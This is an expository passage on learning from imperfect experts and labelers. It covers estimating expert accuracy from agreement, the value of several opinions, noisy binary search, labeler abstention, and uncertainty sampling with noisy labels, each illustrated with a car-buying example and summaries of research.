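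The evidence for Ana is in the pairwise agreements. She agrees with Ben on 14 of the 20 cars and with Cal on 14, but they agree with each other on only 12. If two experts have accuracies q₁ and q₂ and err independently, then

2 × (share of agreement) − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

Three experts give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies. For Ana, (2q − 1)² = 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8, so q is 0.947, the same as the procedure's result. Twenty cars are far too few for a reliable estimate. If Ana had disagreed with the others on two more of the cars where all three agreed, her estimated accuracy would have dropped to 0.724, the same as theirs.

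The full method estimates the share of items in each category and a table for each expert, like the tables for the four mechanics earlier. The tables matter when experts favour one answer. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a worker who sorted websites and marked nearly all of them "G", including 99.9% of true G sites and 99.2% of X sites. Such a worker can be highly accurate if most sites are G, but a "G" from him barely changes the odds. His rare "X" multiplies the odds that the site is X by about 16.

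### When agreement misleads

The procedure assumes that experts err independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose Ben and Cal both copy a service record that is right about 70% of the cars, while Ana inspects the cars herself and is right about 90%. Ben and Cal then agree on every car, and Ana agrees with them on 66%. The equations give Ben and Cal an accuracy of 1 and Ana 0.66, ranking the best mechanic last. Methods based on agreement also cannot correct items that everyone gets wrong, such as the 89 news stories in Totakura and colleagues' data.

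Repeated answers from one expert raise the same problem. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts the procedure to an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides from several views of each slide. It divides the votes for each slide by the number of votes, so that many views of one slide count no more than a single view. It starts from a separate prior for each slide, and it found the system's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without using any labels.

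The method also fails when most of the experts are worse than chance. The equation for Ana gives the square of 2q − 1, so it fits an accuracy of 0.053 as well as 0.947. Reversing all three mechanics' accuracies in this way, along with every inferred answer, fits the data equally well. Programs usually choose between the two solutions by assuming that experts are mostly right. *SkillAggregation* (2024), for example, starts every accuracy at a random value between 0.5 and 1. If that assumption is false, the program chooses the wrong solution and its answers are reversed. A few test questions can show which solution is correct.

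Known answers are also needed when there are only two experts, because how often they agree isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code comments and started the Dawid–Skene procedure from 400 comments that people had labeled.

Finally, accuracy can change over time. If a mechanic was right 90% of the time for the first half of his record and has been guessing since, his average of 70% makes his next answer look worth 1.8 to the buyer when it is worth nothing. Scoring only his recent test questions would reveal the change.

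### Buying more than one answer

Suppose the buyer can consult several mechanics, each right with probability 0.8, whose errors are independent. The last two columns show her expected payoff after fees.

| Answers bought | Value | After a fee of 0.3 each | After a fee of 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Two | 3.52 | 2.92 | 1.52 |
| Three, by majority | 4.544 | 3.644 | 1.544 |
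| Five, by majority | 5.189 | 3.689 | 0.189 |
| Until two agree (2.32 on average) | 4.544 | 3.848 | 2.224 |

The second answer adds 0.32 and the third adds 1.024, another case of increasing returns. If two mechanics disagree, their answers cancel out and the buyer is back at her original 0.6, so she doesn't buy. The second mechanic can talk her out of a purchase but never into one. A third mechanic breaks the tie. The majority of three is right with probability 0.896, so three answers are worth 14 × 0.896 − 8 = 4.544. With a fee of 0.3 per answer, the second gains her only 0.02. A buyer who considers one extra answer at a time might therefore stop at one and miss the larger gain from the third.

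At a fee of 1, one answer is better than two or three bought in advance. But she can ask one mechanic at a time and stop as soon as two agree. The first two agree 68% of the time, so she needs 2.32 answers on average, and she makes the same decisions as she would with all three. This is better than buying a single answer, but only by 0.024.

At that fee she can do better still by treating the two verdicts differently. A second opinion is worth its fee after a first "good" but not after a first "bad", since she was going to stay home anyway. Her best rule is to stop without buying as soon as "bad" is ahead by one and to buy as soon as "good" is ahead by two. This takes 1.86 answers on average and has an expected payoff of 2.33.

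All these gains depend on the mechanics making errors independently. If three mechanics make identical errors, their answers together are worth 3.2, the same as one answer, and at a fee of 1 each she would pay 3 and keep 0.2. If there is some chance that all three copied one source, and they otherwise err independently, then at a fee of 0.3 each, three answers are better than one only if the chance of copying is below about 55%.

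Mechanics' errors can be correlated even if the mechanics are honest and never speak to each other, because some cars are harder to judge. Suppose every mechanic is right on the easy half of the cars, but each is right only 60% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy is still 0.8. But the majority of three is right on only 64.8% of the hard cars, so its overall accuracy is 0.824 and its value is 3.536, instead of 4.544 with independent errors. At a fee of 0.3 each, three answers now leave the buyer with 2.636, less than the 2.9 from one. She does slightly better, at 2.97, if she asks a second mechanic only when the first says "good" and buys only if both say "good". Totakura and colleagues' workers made their mistakes in this uneven way, so calculations that assume independence tend to overstate the value of a larger panel.

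### Weighing experts of unequal accuracy

A majority vote counts every expert equally. If their accuracies differ, Bayes' rule gives each vote a weight equal to the logarithm of the expert's odds of being right:

weight = ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

The agent takes the logarithm of her starting odds, adds the weights of the experts who say "good", and subtracts the weights of those who say "bad".

| Accuracy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
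|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −2.20 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

One expert with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighs two with accuracies of 0.7 each, whose combined weight is 1.69. Someone who guesses at random has zero weight, and someone who is usually wrong has negative weight, so their vote counts toward the opposite answer.

If an expert's errors lean one way, each answer has its own weight, which is the logarithm of how many times as likely that answer is in one state as in the other. The gloomy mechanic's "good" has a weight of 2.30, and his "bad" has a weight of 0.64. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two of three labelers choose category 1, but the probability that they are right is only 0.11. Category 1 is rare, and the two labelers who chose it often apply it by mistake, while the third is more reliable.

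Estimated weights can be badly wrong when the record is short. An expert who gets ten out of ten test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and so an infinite weight, which would let him overrule any number of others. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each record avoids this, and gives him an accuracy of 11/12 and a weight of 2.40. The weights are also valid only if the experts' errors are independent, since three experts who copied the same answer would have it counted three times.

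### Matching questions to experts

The agent can choose which expert to ask each question instead of asking everyone the same one. Donmez and Carbonell's *Proactive learning* (2008) brought this choice into active learning. Earlier methods assumed a single expert who was never wrong, always answered and always charged the same. Proactive learning drops these assumptions and chooses the question and the expert together, within a budget. In *Cost-Effective Active Learning from Diverse Labelers*, Huang, Chen and colleagues also select pairs of items and labelers, since a cheap labeler with a mediocre record may still be accurate on some kinds of item. These methods need estimates of each labeler's accuracy, which *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* proposes to learn while the labels come in.

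A common arrangement combines cheap, weak labelers with a costly, strong one. Suppose the buyer can consult apprentices with an accuracy of 0.8 for 0.3 each, or a specialist who is never wrong for 2. She expects to end up with 4 if she asks only the specialist, 3.85 if she asks apprentices until two agree, and 4.20 if she asks two apprentices and calls the specialist only when they disagree. She would lose this advantage if the apprentices always made the same errors, because they would never disagree and she would never call the specialist.

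Zhang and Chaudhuri's *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* describes a program that learns to predict where the weak labeler will differ from the strong one. They prove that using the weak labeler substantially reduces the number of expensive labels needed from the strong one if the two agree on a constant fraction of the examples near the boundary between categories. Agreement on easy examples far from the boundary isn't enough, because an active learner rarely needs to ask about those.

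The agent can also change the question to suit the expert. Suppose a mechanic judges whole cars with an accuracy of 0.65, which is worth 1.1 to the buyer, but never makes a mistake about gearboxes. If half of the bad cars and none of the good ones have a bad gearbox, asking only about the gearbox is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 2, because the buyer avoids half of the bad cars and buys all the others.

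Perevalov and Grace (2018), in *Towards the full information chain theory*, work through a case of this kind. A firm has to order stock when demand could be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, and its uncertainty costs it 17.19 on average. It can ask one of two sources a single yes-or-no question, such as whether demand will be below 25. Both sources have the same limited capacity to answer, but one knows more about low demand. Each gets the question that suits it best. The source that knows more about low demand gets an easier question, with an error probability of 0.21, and cuts the loss by 23%. The other has an error probability of 0.56 and cuts the loss by 10%. An error here is a reply unrelated to the truth, so even the second source is informative. The example compares different sources, so it doesn't show that the easiest question is always best. In the paper's model, a question that is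 too easy leaves some of the source's capacity unused.

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* studies how to divide a batch of questions among labelers who can each answer only a limited number. Its error model assumes that labelers make more mistakes on harder questions. Under this model, giving the hardest questions to the most accurate labelers minimises the largest error rate in the batch. The paper's method, OLAS, assigns questions this way and excludes any whose predicted error rate is too high.

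The study compared OLAS with seven alternatives on five datasets, using simulated labelers. It scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed members of a category and false ones. OLAS came first on four datasets under one model of error and on all five under another, sometimes by wide margins, such as 0.913 against 0.144 for the next best on a set of radar signals. But these margins are weak evidence of how OLAS would perform with real labelers. In the simulation, a label was wrong if its predicted error reached 0.2, and OLAS refused labels with a predicted error above 0.2, so it avoided nearly all wrong labels by construction. The paper acknowledges that the two rules are not independent.

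Its test on music is more informative. In that test, 44 online workers had assigned 700 clips to ten genres, with an average accuracy of 0.733. The researchers set aside 140 clips with known genres to measure the workers and fit the error model. Assigning clips to the best-suited workers instead of random ones raised the score from 0.650 to 0.677 when the program chose clips at random, and from 0.671 to 0.690 when it chose the clips it was least sure about. OLAS scored 0.682. Each worker had labeled only some of the clips, so most of the possible answers were missing and the fitted model supplied them. Better matching seems to raise the score by two or three percentage points, though the test was partly simulated.

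Matching can also stop the agent from learning about its experts. A labeler with a poor early score gets only easy items, so they have no chance to show that the score was wrong about hard ones.

### Labeling again or labeling something new

A program that learns from labels can spend its next fee on another label for an item that already has one or on a label for a new item. Wrong labels slow its learning, but so does having too few examples.

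Totakura and colleagues compared eight methods on their crowd labels for news stories, consumer complaints and film plots. Two methods, ActiveLab and Incremental, can send the same text to several workers. Two others, CEAL (Huang and colleagues' method) and ImpOr, look for the best worker for each text. The remaining four choose workers at random and differ in how they choose texts. Each method began with 500 correctly labeled texts and trained the language model BERT over ten rounds. The budget was 100 units per round, and workers charged from 1 to 10 units depending on their accuracy.

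No method did best on every dataset. ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr led on news, but none was significantly better than choosing both texts and workers at random. Accuracy hardly changed from round to round, probably because training on the 500 initial texts had already brought the program close to its best accuracy. ActiveLab did best on complaints, significantly ahead of Incremental and ImpOr. Incremental did best on film plots, where the workers were least accurate, and ImpOr did worst. Totakura and colleagues conclude that combining several workers' labels is probably better than searching for the best worker.

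They explain the film result by the quality of the labels.

| Method, on film plots | Texts labeled per round | Correctly labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| ActiveLab | 23.3 | 10.2 |
| CEAL | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| ImpOr | 27.6 | 13.0 |
| Random text, random worker | 20.1 | 11.4 |

ImpOr added more than 14 wrong labels per round and Incremental only one, which fits the explanation. But CEAL did significantly worse than Incremental even though it had several times as many correct labels and a higher share of its labels were correct, so the choice of texts must matter too.

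The study also left out the cost of testing each worker's accuracy on 500 texts with known answers. At the workers' own prices, a panel of ten would charge 27,500 units to label those texts, compared with the 1,000 that each method spent on labels. Leaving out this cost makes methods that need to know which workers are good look cheaper than they are.

Relabeling is also possible with only one annotator. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) simulated an annotator who mislabeled 30% of images, and spent part of a fixed budget asking the same annotator again. Their program selects suspicious labels to recheck, meaning those close to the boundary between categories or inconsistent with the labels of similar images. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and medical tissue. Late in training, it reached an accuracy of 0.95 on digits, compared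 with 0.88 with random rechecking and 0.91 with ActiveLab. On clothing it reached 0.74, compared with 0.69 for random rechecking, and on objects 0.47, compared with 0.43.

They also tested a more realistic annotator, who confused similar digits such as 1 and 7. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 84.9% with their method, 83.7% with ActiveLab and 70.1% without relabeling, even though the approach without relabeling spent its whole budget on new images. ActiveLab was ahead at round 35, so the results support rechecking labels more clearly than they support either method over the other.

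Forhad and Shi argue that each recheck makes a wrong label less likely, but their formula gives the chance of a given number of errors, not the chance that the current label is wrong. If each new answer replaces the old one and the annotator always errs 30% of the time, rechecking labels at random leaves 30% of them wrong no matter how often the program does it. To do better, the program has to recheck labels that are more than 30% likely to be wrong, or combine the answers. Their simulated annotator also errs independently on each recheck, while a real one may repeat the same mistake.

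The evidence supports getting second opinions on doubtful labels, but not on every label. In the music study, majority voting collected votes from every labeler on each clip it chose, so it covered far fewer clips than the other methods. It scored only 0.577, the worst of the eight. ActiveLab, Incremental, and the program by Forhad and Shi instead choose which labels to check.

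## Learning a rule from a labeler who errs or abstains

The buyer uses each answer to judge one car, but a program that learns a rule also uses each label to judge many other cases, so a wrong label can do much more damage. The simplest rule to learn is a cut-off on a line. Suppose a dealer has 1,023 cars of the same model in order of mileage. Every car up to some mileage has a sound gearbox, and every car beyond it has a worn one. The cut-off may lie before the first car, after the last, or between any two neighbours, which makes 1,024 possible positions. The dealer's program has to find the right position, and it can have a mechanic inspect any car it chooses.

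### Binary search and one wrong label

If the mechanic is never wrong, the program should start with car 512, in the middle. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so ten answers are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the program chose cars at random, it would have to ask about roughly two-thirds of them on average before it could be sure.

Now suppose the cut-off lies just after car 700, and the mechanic mistakenly reports that car 512 is worn. The program discards every position above that car and asks about cars 256, 384, 448 and so on, which the mechanic correctly reports are sound. It then places the cut-off just before car 512 and misclassifies 189 sound cars. The other nine answers were right, but they couldn't reveal the mistake because the program never asked about any car above 512. A mistake on the last question would have moved the cut-off by only one car.

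If the mechanic errs 10% of the time, independently, all ten answers are right with a probability of only 0.35.

### Repetition and probabilistic search

One way to reduce these errors is to have each car inspected several times and follow the majority. At an error rate of 0.1, inspecting each of the ten cars seven times takes 70 inspections and gives a 97% chance that all ten majority verdicts are right. Stopping work on a car as soon as one verdict leads by three takes only 37 inspections on average and gives a 99% chance that all ten verdicts are right.

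Probabilistic search doesn't rule out any position. It works as follows:

1. Give every position the same probability, 1/1,024.
2. Ask about the car at the median, which has half of the probability on either side.
3. Multiply the probability of each position on the side that the answer favours by 2(1 − η), and of each position on the other side by 2η. At an error rate of 0.1, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2.
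4. Go back to step 2, and stop when one position is probable enough.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. After the mistaken verdict on car 512, the positions above it keep a total probability of 0.1. The next median is near car 284, which the mechanic correctly calls sound, and the probability above car 512 rises to 0.18. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.32 and then 0.58. The median is then back above car 512, so the search has recovered from the mistake after three more questions.

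The idea of asking at the median comes from communication theory. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces it to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over a noisy line when the sender can see what the receiver gets. At each step, the sender reports whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current beliefs. Later work proved that the expected distance between the receiver's estimate and the true number shrinks exponentially with the number of messages.

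Information theory limits how fast any search can be. The entropy of an error rate η is

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

It measures, in bits, how uncertain a listener is about whether an answer is right. It is 0 when the expert is never wrong and 1 when the expert tosses a coin. An answer to a question that splits the probability evenly therefore supplies 1 − H(η) bits. Finding one of N equally likely positions takes log₂ N bits, so a search that is nearly always right needs about

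log₂ N ÷ (1 − H(η))

answers or more. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give an algorithm that comes within lower-order terms of this limit, and they correct gaps in an earlier proof.

The table below compares the limit with the two repairs for 1,024 positions. Its last three columns give the number of answers needed for at least a 95% chance of finding the right position.

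| Error rate | Bits per answer | Information limit | Probabilistic search (average, at most) | Repeating until one verdict leads by enough (average) | Repeating a fixed number of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 19 | 33 | 37 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 84 | 131 | 174 | 390 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 344 | 513 | 643 | about 1,600 |

The figures for probabilistic search come from a bound that *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) attributes to Burnashev and Zigangirov. With a labeler who is right 60% of the time, the program can still find the exact position, but it needs more than thirty times as many answers as with a perfect labeler.

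Prior knowledge reduces the number of answers needed. If the positions are not equally likely, Dereniowski and colleagues' result uses the entropy of the prior in place of log₂ N. If the dealer is 90% sure that the cut-off lies within a given stretch of 32 positions, the limit at an error rate of 0.1 drops from 19 answers to about 11.

All of these counts assume that errors in different answers are independent. Probabilistic search depends on this as much as repetition does, because it soon asks about the same few cars repeatedly. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) proves that even when errors are correlated, a search that takes several majority votes at each step still finishes, with a small chance of a wrong result. The proof requires a limit on the probability of each possible opening sequence of right and wrong answers.

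### Errors that grow near the boundary

So far the error rate has been the same for every car. In practice, the mechanic will make more mistakes about cars close to the cut-off. But once the search has narrowed, only questions about those cars can give the program new information, so the most informative questions are also the hardest to answer.

Gretta and Price give the example of the LD50, the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Nearly every animal survives a dose far below it and nearly every animal dies from a dose far above it, but close to it an animal is about as likely to die as to survive, so each test provides little information. No practical number of tests can separate two neighbouring doses. Gretta and Price therefore look for any dose with a death rate within a given tolerance of the 50% target.

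Probabilistic search can fail here because it may keep moving among doses that are all nearly right without settling on one. Gretta and Price prove that when it runs for long enough, a certain share of the doses it visits are good enough. Their algorithm takes a few evenly spaced doses from the list of those visited and runs a second, less efficient search among them. With a billion positions and a tolerance of 0.1, repetition used 2.3 times as many samples as their algorithm. They also tested two older algorithms that beat repetition in theory, but both did worse in the tests. They estimate that the better of the two would beat repetition only with more than 10 to the power of 10¹¹ positions.

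A *noise condition* describes how η(x), the probability that the labeler gets example x wrong, varies from one example to another. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) compares several noise conditions, including bounded and Tsybakov noise.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | The error rate is the same for every example and below one half. | η(x) = η < 1/2 |
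| Bounded (Massart) noise | The error rate may vary, but it never exceeds a ceiling below one half. | η(x) ≤ η_max < 1/2 |
| Tsybakov noise | The error rate may come arbitrarily close to one half, but few examples are that hard. | P(1/2 − η(x) ≤ t) ≤ c·t^κ for every t > 0 |

In the last row, P is the share of examples that satisfy the inequality, and c and κ are constants. A larger κ means that fewer examples have an error rate near one half. Suppose the cars are spread evenly along a line of length 1 and the error rate at distance Δ from the cut-off is (1 − Δ)/2. The error rate is then within t of one half only for cars within 2t of the cut-off. These cars make up at most a fraction 4t of the total, so κ is 1.

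Under bounded noise, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η_max)², so a ceiling of 0.4 requires about 16 times as many labels as a ceiling of 0.1. Under Tsybakov noise, the number also depends heavily on the allowed excess error ε, which is how much more often the learned rule errs than the best possible one. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, give the minimum number of labels as on the order of ε^(−2/(1+κ)). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10 labels if κ is 3, 100 if κ is 1, and 10,000 if κ is 0, which allows any number of the labeler's answers to be coin tosses.

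Hanneke and Yang prove that even under Tsybakov noise, a learner that chooses its questions eventually needs fewer labels than one that receives random examples, for any class of rules of limited complexity. Part of their method is to avoid asking too many queries about the noisiest examples.

A cut-off is also an unusually easy rule to search for. Suppose the worn gearboxes came from one bad batch and occupy a short stretch somewhere in the line of cars. If the mechanic finds that car 512 is sound, he rules out almost nothing, because the stretch could be anywhere else. Hanneke and Yang measure this difficulty with the *star number*. It is the size of the largest set of examples in which some permitted rule's label for any single example can be changed, leaving the rest of the set the same, by switching to another permitted rule. The star number is 2 for cut-offs and infinite for stretches.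 When it is infinite, even a learner with a perfect labeler needs on the order of 1/ε labels, about as many as with random examples.

### What a refusal is worth

A labeler who finds some cases too hard may do better to abstain than to guess. In the car buyer's problem, suppose the mechanic is right 90% of the time about the easy half of the cars and can only guess about the hard half. He can tell which cars are hard, and they are as likely to be good as the easy ones.

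If he has to give a verdict on every car, his accuracy is 0.7 and his answers are worth 14 × 0.7 − 8 = 1.8 to the buyer. If he can say "I don't know" about the hard cars, he gives a verdict half of the time, with an accuracy of 0.9, and each verdict is worth 14 × 0.9 − 8 = 4.6. When he doesn't give one, she stays home, as she would have without him, so his answers are worth 4.6 ÷ 2 = 2.3.

The difference of 0.5 comes from purchases she makes on his guesses. A quarter of the time, the car is hard to judge and he guesses "good", so she buys at an expected loss of 2. At a fee of 2, he is worth hiring only if he can abstain.

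Forcing the labeler to guess garbles his answers, so honest refusals can never be worth less than forced guesses. But refusing helps only if he knows which cars are hard. If he refused to label a random half of the cars, his answers would be worth only 0.9. If he chooses which half to refuse, his answers are worth more than 1.8 only if he recognises at least 82% of the hard cars.

### Searching with refusals

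A program that looks for a cut-off can learn from refusals in another way. If the mechanic refuses more often near the cut-off, a rising rate of refusals shows that the search is getting close. Yan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It keeps an interval that should contain the cut-off, and repeats these steps:

1. Query three points, at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the interval. Record whether the labeler replied at each point and which label came back.
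2. Compare how often the labeler replies. If replies are significantly more common at the first quarter than at the midpoint, the cut-off is closer to the midpoint, so drop the part of the interval before the first quarter. If they are more common at the third quarter than at the midpoint, drop the part after the third quarter.
3. Compare the labels. If most labels at the first quarter are the ones that belong below the cut-off, drop the part before it. If most labels at the third quarter are the ones that belong above the cut-off, drop the part after it.
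4. If no test is significant yet, query the same three points again.

Each successful test leaves three quarters of the interval. If the whole line has length 1, about 14 rounds are enough to locate the cut-off to within ε = 0.01. (In this algorithm ε is a distance along the line, not an excess error.)

Yan and colleagues need only a weak condition to guarantee that the result is right when the algorithm stops. The labeler's abstention rate must not fall as examples get closer to the cut-off, and the labels must be wrong at most half the time. The number of queries depends on two stronger conditions. Let Δ be the distance from the cut-off.

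Suppose first that the program is given only upper limits on how often the labeler abstains or errs. The chance of a reply is at least of order Δ^α, and the error rate among replies is at most (1 − CΔ^β)/2 for some constant C. At distance ε, the program may need ε^(−α) queries to get one reply. Those replies may favor the correct label by only about ε^β, so detecting the difference takes around ε^(−2β) replies. The total is of order ε^(−α−2β) queries, or a million when α = β = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

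Suppose instead that the chance of a reply falls in proportion to Δ^α as the examples approach the cut-off. The program can then ignore the labels and compare reply rates, which takes only about ε^(−α) queries, or 100 in the example. Yan and colleagues use a more general condition, that the chance of a reply must fall by at least a fixed proportion whenever the distance to the cut-off shrinks by a third or more.

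With α = 1, the labeler replies to 1% of queries at a point 0.01 from the cut-off and 2% at a point 0.02 away. About 2,000 queries at each point are enough to show this difference with reasonable confidence. With C = 1, the labels at the farther point are wrong 49% of the time, so the program would need about 17,000 labels, and about 845,000 queries to get them, to tell from the labels which side of the cut-off the point is on.

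The algorithm doesn't need to know α, β or C, and Yan and colleagues prove lower bounds that nearly match both counts. They also compare two labelers, one of which gives a random label in cases where the other abstains. If the chance of this is 1 − Δ at distance Δ from the cut-off, locating the cut-off takes on the order of ε^(−2) queries with the labeler that guesses but only ε^(−1) with the one that abstains, because an abstention never gives false evidence about which side the cut-off is on.

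The program learns nothing about the cut-off from refusals if the refusal rate is the same everywhere. In Yan and colleagues' example, the labeler abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so a program searching within that range has to rely on the labels it receives. Refusals are also uninformative if the mechanic refuses because he is busy. They can even mislead the program if the labeler declines the *easy* cases, for example because he thinks they waste his time. Reply rates then rise towards the cut-off, which violates the algorithm's basic condition, so the algorithm may drop the wrong part of the interval.

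Rules with more dimensions take more questions to learn. If the cut-off mileage also depends on a car's age, the algorithm searches for the cut-off at many different ages and fits a smooth curve through the results.

### When the abstention rate is unknown

Yan and colleagues' program measures reply rates by asking about the same point many times. But many labelers give the same reply each time, so asking again about an example they refused to label wastes a query. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, study such labelers under a fixed query budget that counts refusals.

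Their program keeps two sets of probabilities, one over possible rules and one over possible patterns of abstention. A pattern r gives the probability r(x) that the labeler will refuse example x. After each query, the program updates them by Bayes' rule:

- If a label comes back, multiply the probability of each rule by the chance that the rule would produce that label, and the probability of each pattern by 1 − r(x).
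- If the labeler refuses, multiply the probability of each pattern by r(x) and leave the rules unchanged.

The second step treats refusals as unrelated to the rule. In Yan and colleagues' setting they are the most useful evidence about it.

The program then has to decide what to ask next. In one version, it chooses the example with the highest value of

1 − r̃² − (1 − r̃)² Σ p(y)²

where r̃ is its current estimate of the chance of a refusal and p(y) is the probability of each label. This is the chance that two independent draws from the possible replies would differ, so it is high when the program can't predict the reply. If two labels are equally likely, the formula gives 0.5 for an example that the labeler is sure to label, 0.67 for one with a one-in-three chance of a refusal, and 0 for one that the labeler is sure to refuse. The program accepts some risk of a refusal because it also learns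 about the labeler that way.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this greedy choice achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible average result for the same number of queries. The result here is how far the replies narrow down the joint set of rules and abstention patterns, not how accurate the final rule is.

They tested accuracy by sorting newsgroup posts into pairs of topics, with up to 300 queries and three kinds of simulated labeler.

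| What the labeler refuses | Share of refusals at which the method beat both random choice and ordinary active learning | With a good estimate of the abstention pattern in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts unrelated to the task | Above 40% | Above 30% |
| Easy posts, far from the boundary | Above 50% | At most shares |
| Hard posts, near the boundary | 20% to 40% only | At all shares |

When refusals are rare, learning which labelers refuse which questions takes more effort than it saves. Refusals on hard posts are the most difficult case because the labeler declines the questions whose answers would help the program most. This case is also realistic, since workers paid per label may skip posts that take longer to label. A program that faces such refusals has good reason to reuse its record of a labeler's refusals in the next task.

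### Programs that seek out noise

A common way to choose questions is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the program requests labels for the examples whose predictions are least certain. A prediction may be uncertain because the program has too few labels for similar examples, or because the labels themselves are close to random. In the second case, more labels will hardly reduce the uncertainty. A program that can't distinguish the two cases may use its labeling budget on examples that nobody can label well, which researchers call noise-seeking.

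The program needs on the order of 1/t² labels to tell whether a label's true probability is 1/2 + t or 1/2 − t, which is around 10,000 labels for t = 0.01. Finding out would improve its predictions very little, because either prediction would be wrong about half the time. Meanwhile, the program may be collecting too few labels for cases where its mistakes matter more.

Zhu and Nowak avoid the problem by letting the program, rather than the labeler, abstain. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1, so a random guess has an average loss of 1/2. Abstaining has a slightly smaller loss, 1/2 − γ, where γ is a small number such as 0.01. The program keeps every candidate model that fits the labels so far almost as well as the best one. For each new example, it computes the range of probabilities that these models assign to a positive label and uses that range to choose one of three actions.

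| Range of predicted probabilities | What the program does (with γ = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| Entirely within γ of one half, such as 0.495 to 0.505 | Abstains and doesn't ask |
| Entirely on one side of one half, such as 0.6 to 0.8 | Predicts and doesn't ask |
| Anything else, such as 0.45 to 0.7 | Asks for the label |

An ordinary uncertainty-based learner would keep asking in the first case. Zhu and Nowak prove that for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every such learner has an excess error of at least order 1/B, while their program gets below any target set in advance. An error of order 1/B is roughly what a learner could get from random examples with clean labels, so on such a problem an uncertainty-based learner loses the main benefit of choosing its questions.

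Even with no condition on the noise, abstention lets the number of labels needed grow only with a power of log(1/ε), whereas it can otherwise grow with 1/ε². *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) had already proved that savings of this size are possible, but Zhu and Nowak point out that its method is not computationally efficient in general. Their own method needs only a standard curve-fitting routine. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, extends the approach to neural networks.

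The saving has two limits. The count still includes a factor of 1/γ², so for γ = 0.01 it starts in the tens of thousands, and making γ as small as ε would cancel the gain. The comparison also favors the program, which may abstain, over the best rule that may not. Zhu and Nowak show that the advantage disappears when the program is compared with the best rule that may also abstain, because the program would then have to work out exactly which cases deserve an abstention.

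With high probability, the program abstains only when each label's true probability is within γ of 1/2, so it doesn't pass easy cases to a human expert. If the noise is bounded and γ is small enough, it never abstains.

### Testing uncertainty sampling with bad labels

These proofs concern worst cases. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) measured how much labeling errors hurt uncertainty sampling on three public datasets: breast tumours (569 cases), banknotes (1,372) and signals from a gamma-ray telescope (19,020). The learner was logistic regression, a simple standard model. It began with 20 correct labels and requested more in batches of five, up to 120. Uy ran uncertainty sampling and random sampling side by side 100 times on each dataset, with average error rates from 0 to 0.30.

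The score was balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two categories) over the whole run from 20 to 120 labels. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.77 percentage points on tumours, 1.45 on banknotes and 1.09 on telescope signals.

Uy then tested two kinds of error. One had the same rate for every example, while the other had the same average rate but became more frequent as examples got harder, up to a rate of 0.45. A separate model judged the difficulty, so the learner's own uncertainty didn't determine where the errors fell. If uncertainty sampling suffers from choosing hard examples that the labeler often gets wrong, it should lose more of its advantage under the second kind of error. This happened only on the tumour data, where the advantage shrank by an extra 0.84 to 1.26 points at error rates from 0.025 to 0.20. There was no reliable difference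 on the other two datasets. The average advantage over the whole run never fell below zero on any dataset, even at an error rate of 0.30.

Errors on hard cases might do more harm because the program collects more wrong labels, or because each wrong label does more damage near the boundary. To separate these effects, Uy reran uncertainty sampling with errors spread evenly, at a rate that gave the program the same average share of wrong labels by the end. Errors near the boundary did no detectable extra damage. On the telescope data, they did significantly less damage at two error rates, by 1.38 and 1.89 points. The reason can't be determined from this experiment.

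The results suggest that small projects can keep using uncertainty sampling even if their labelers struggle with hard cases. But they don't contradict the theory, because capping the error rate at 0.45 keeps the noise bounded and rules out the pure coin tosses that trap a learner in Zhu and Nowak's proof. The errors were also simulated, and the program requested each label only once.

The size of the advantage also depends on the number of labels and the measure used. On clean tumour data, it peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.27 by 400. On clean telescope data, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy at 120 labels by 1.12 points but ranked the signals worse. When Uy allowed only 1% of background events to pass as gamma rays, uncertainty sampling found 3.2 points fewer of the real ones than random sampling, and at 10% it found 9.2 points fewer. According to the dataset's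 documentation, a false gamma ray is worse than a missed one, so an astronomer might well prefer random sampling.

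## Letting an imperfect mentor choose the action

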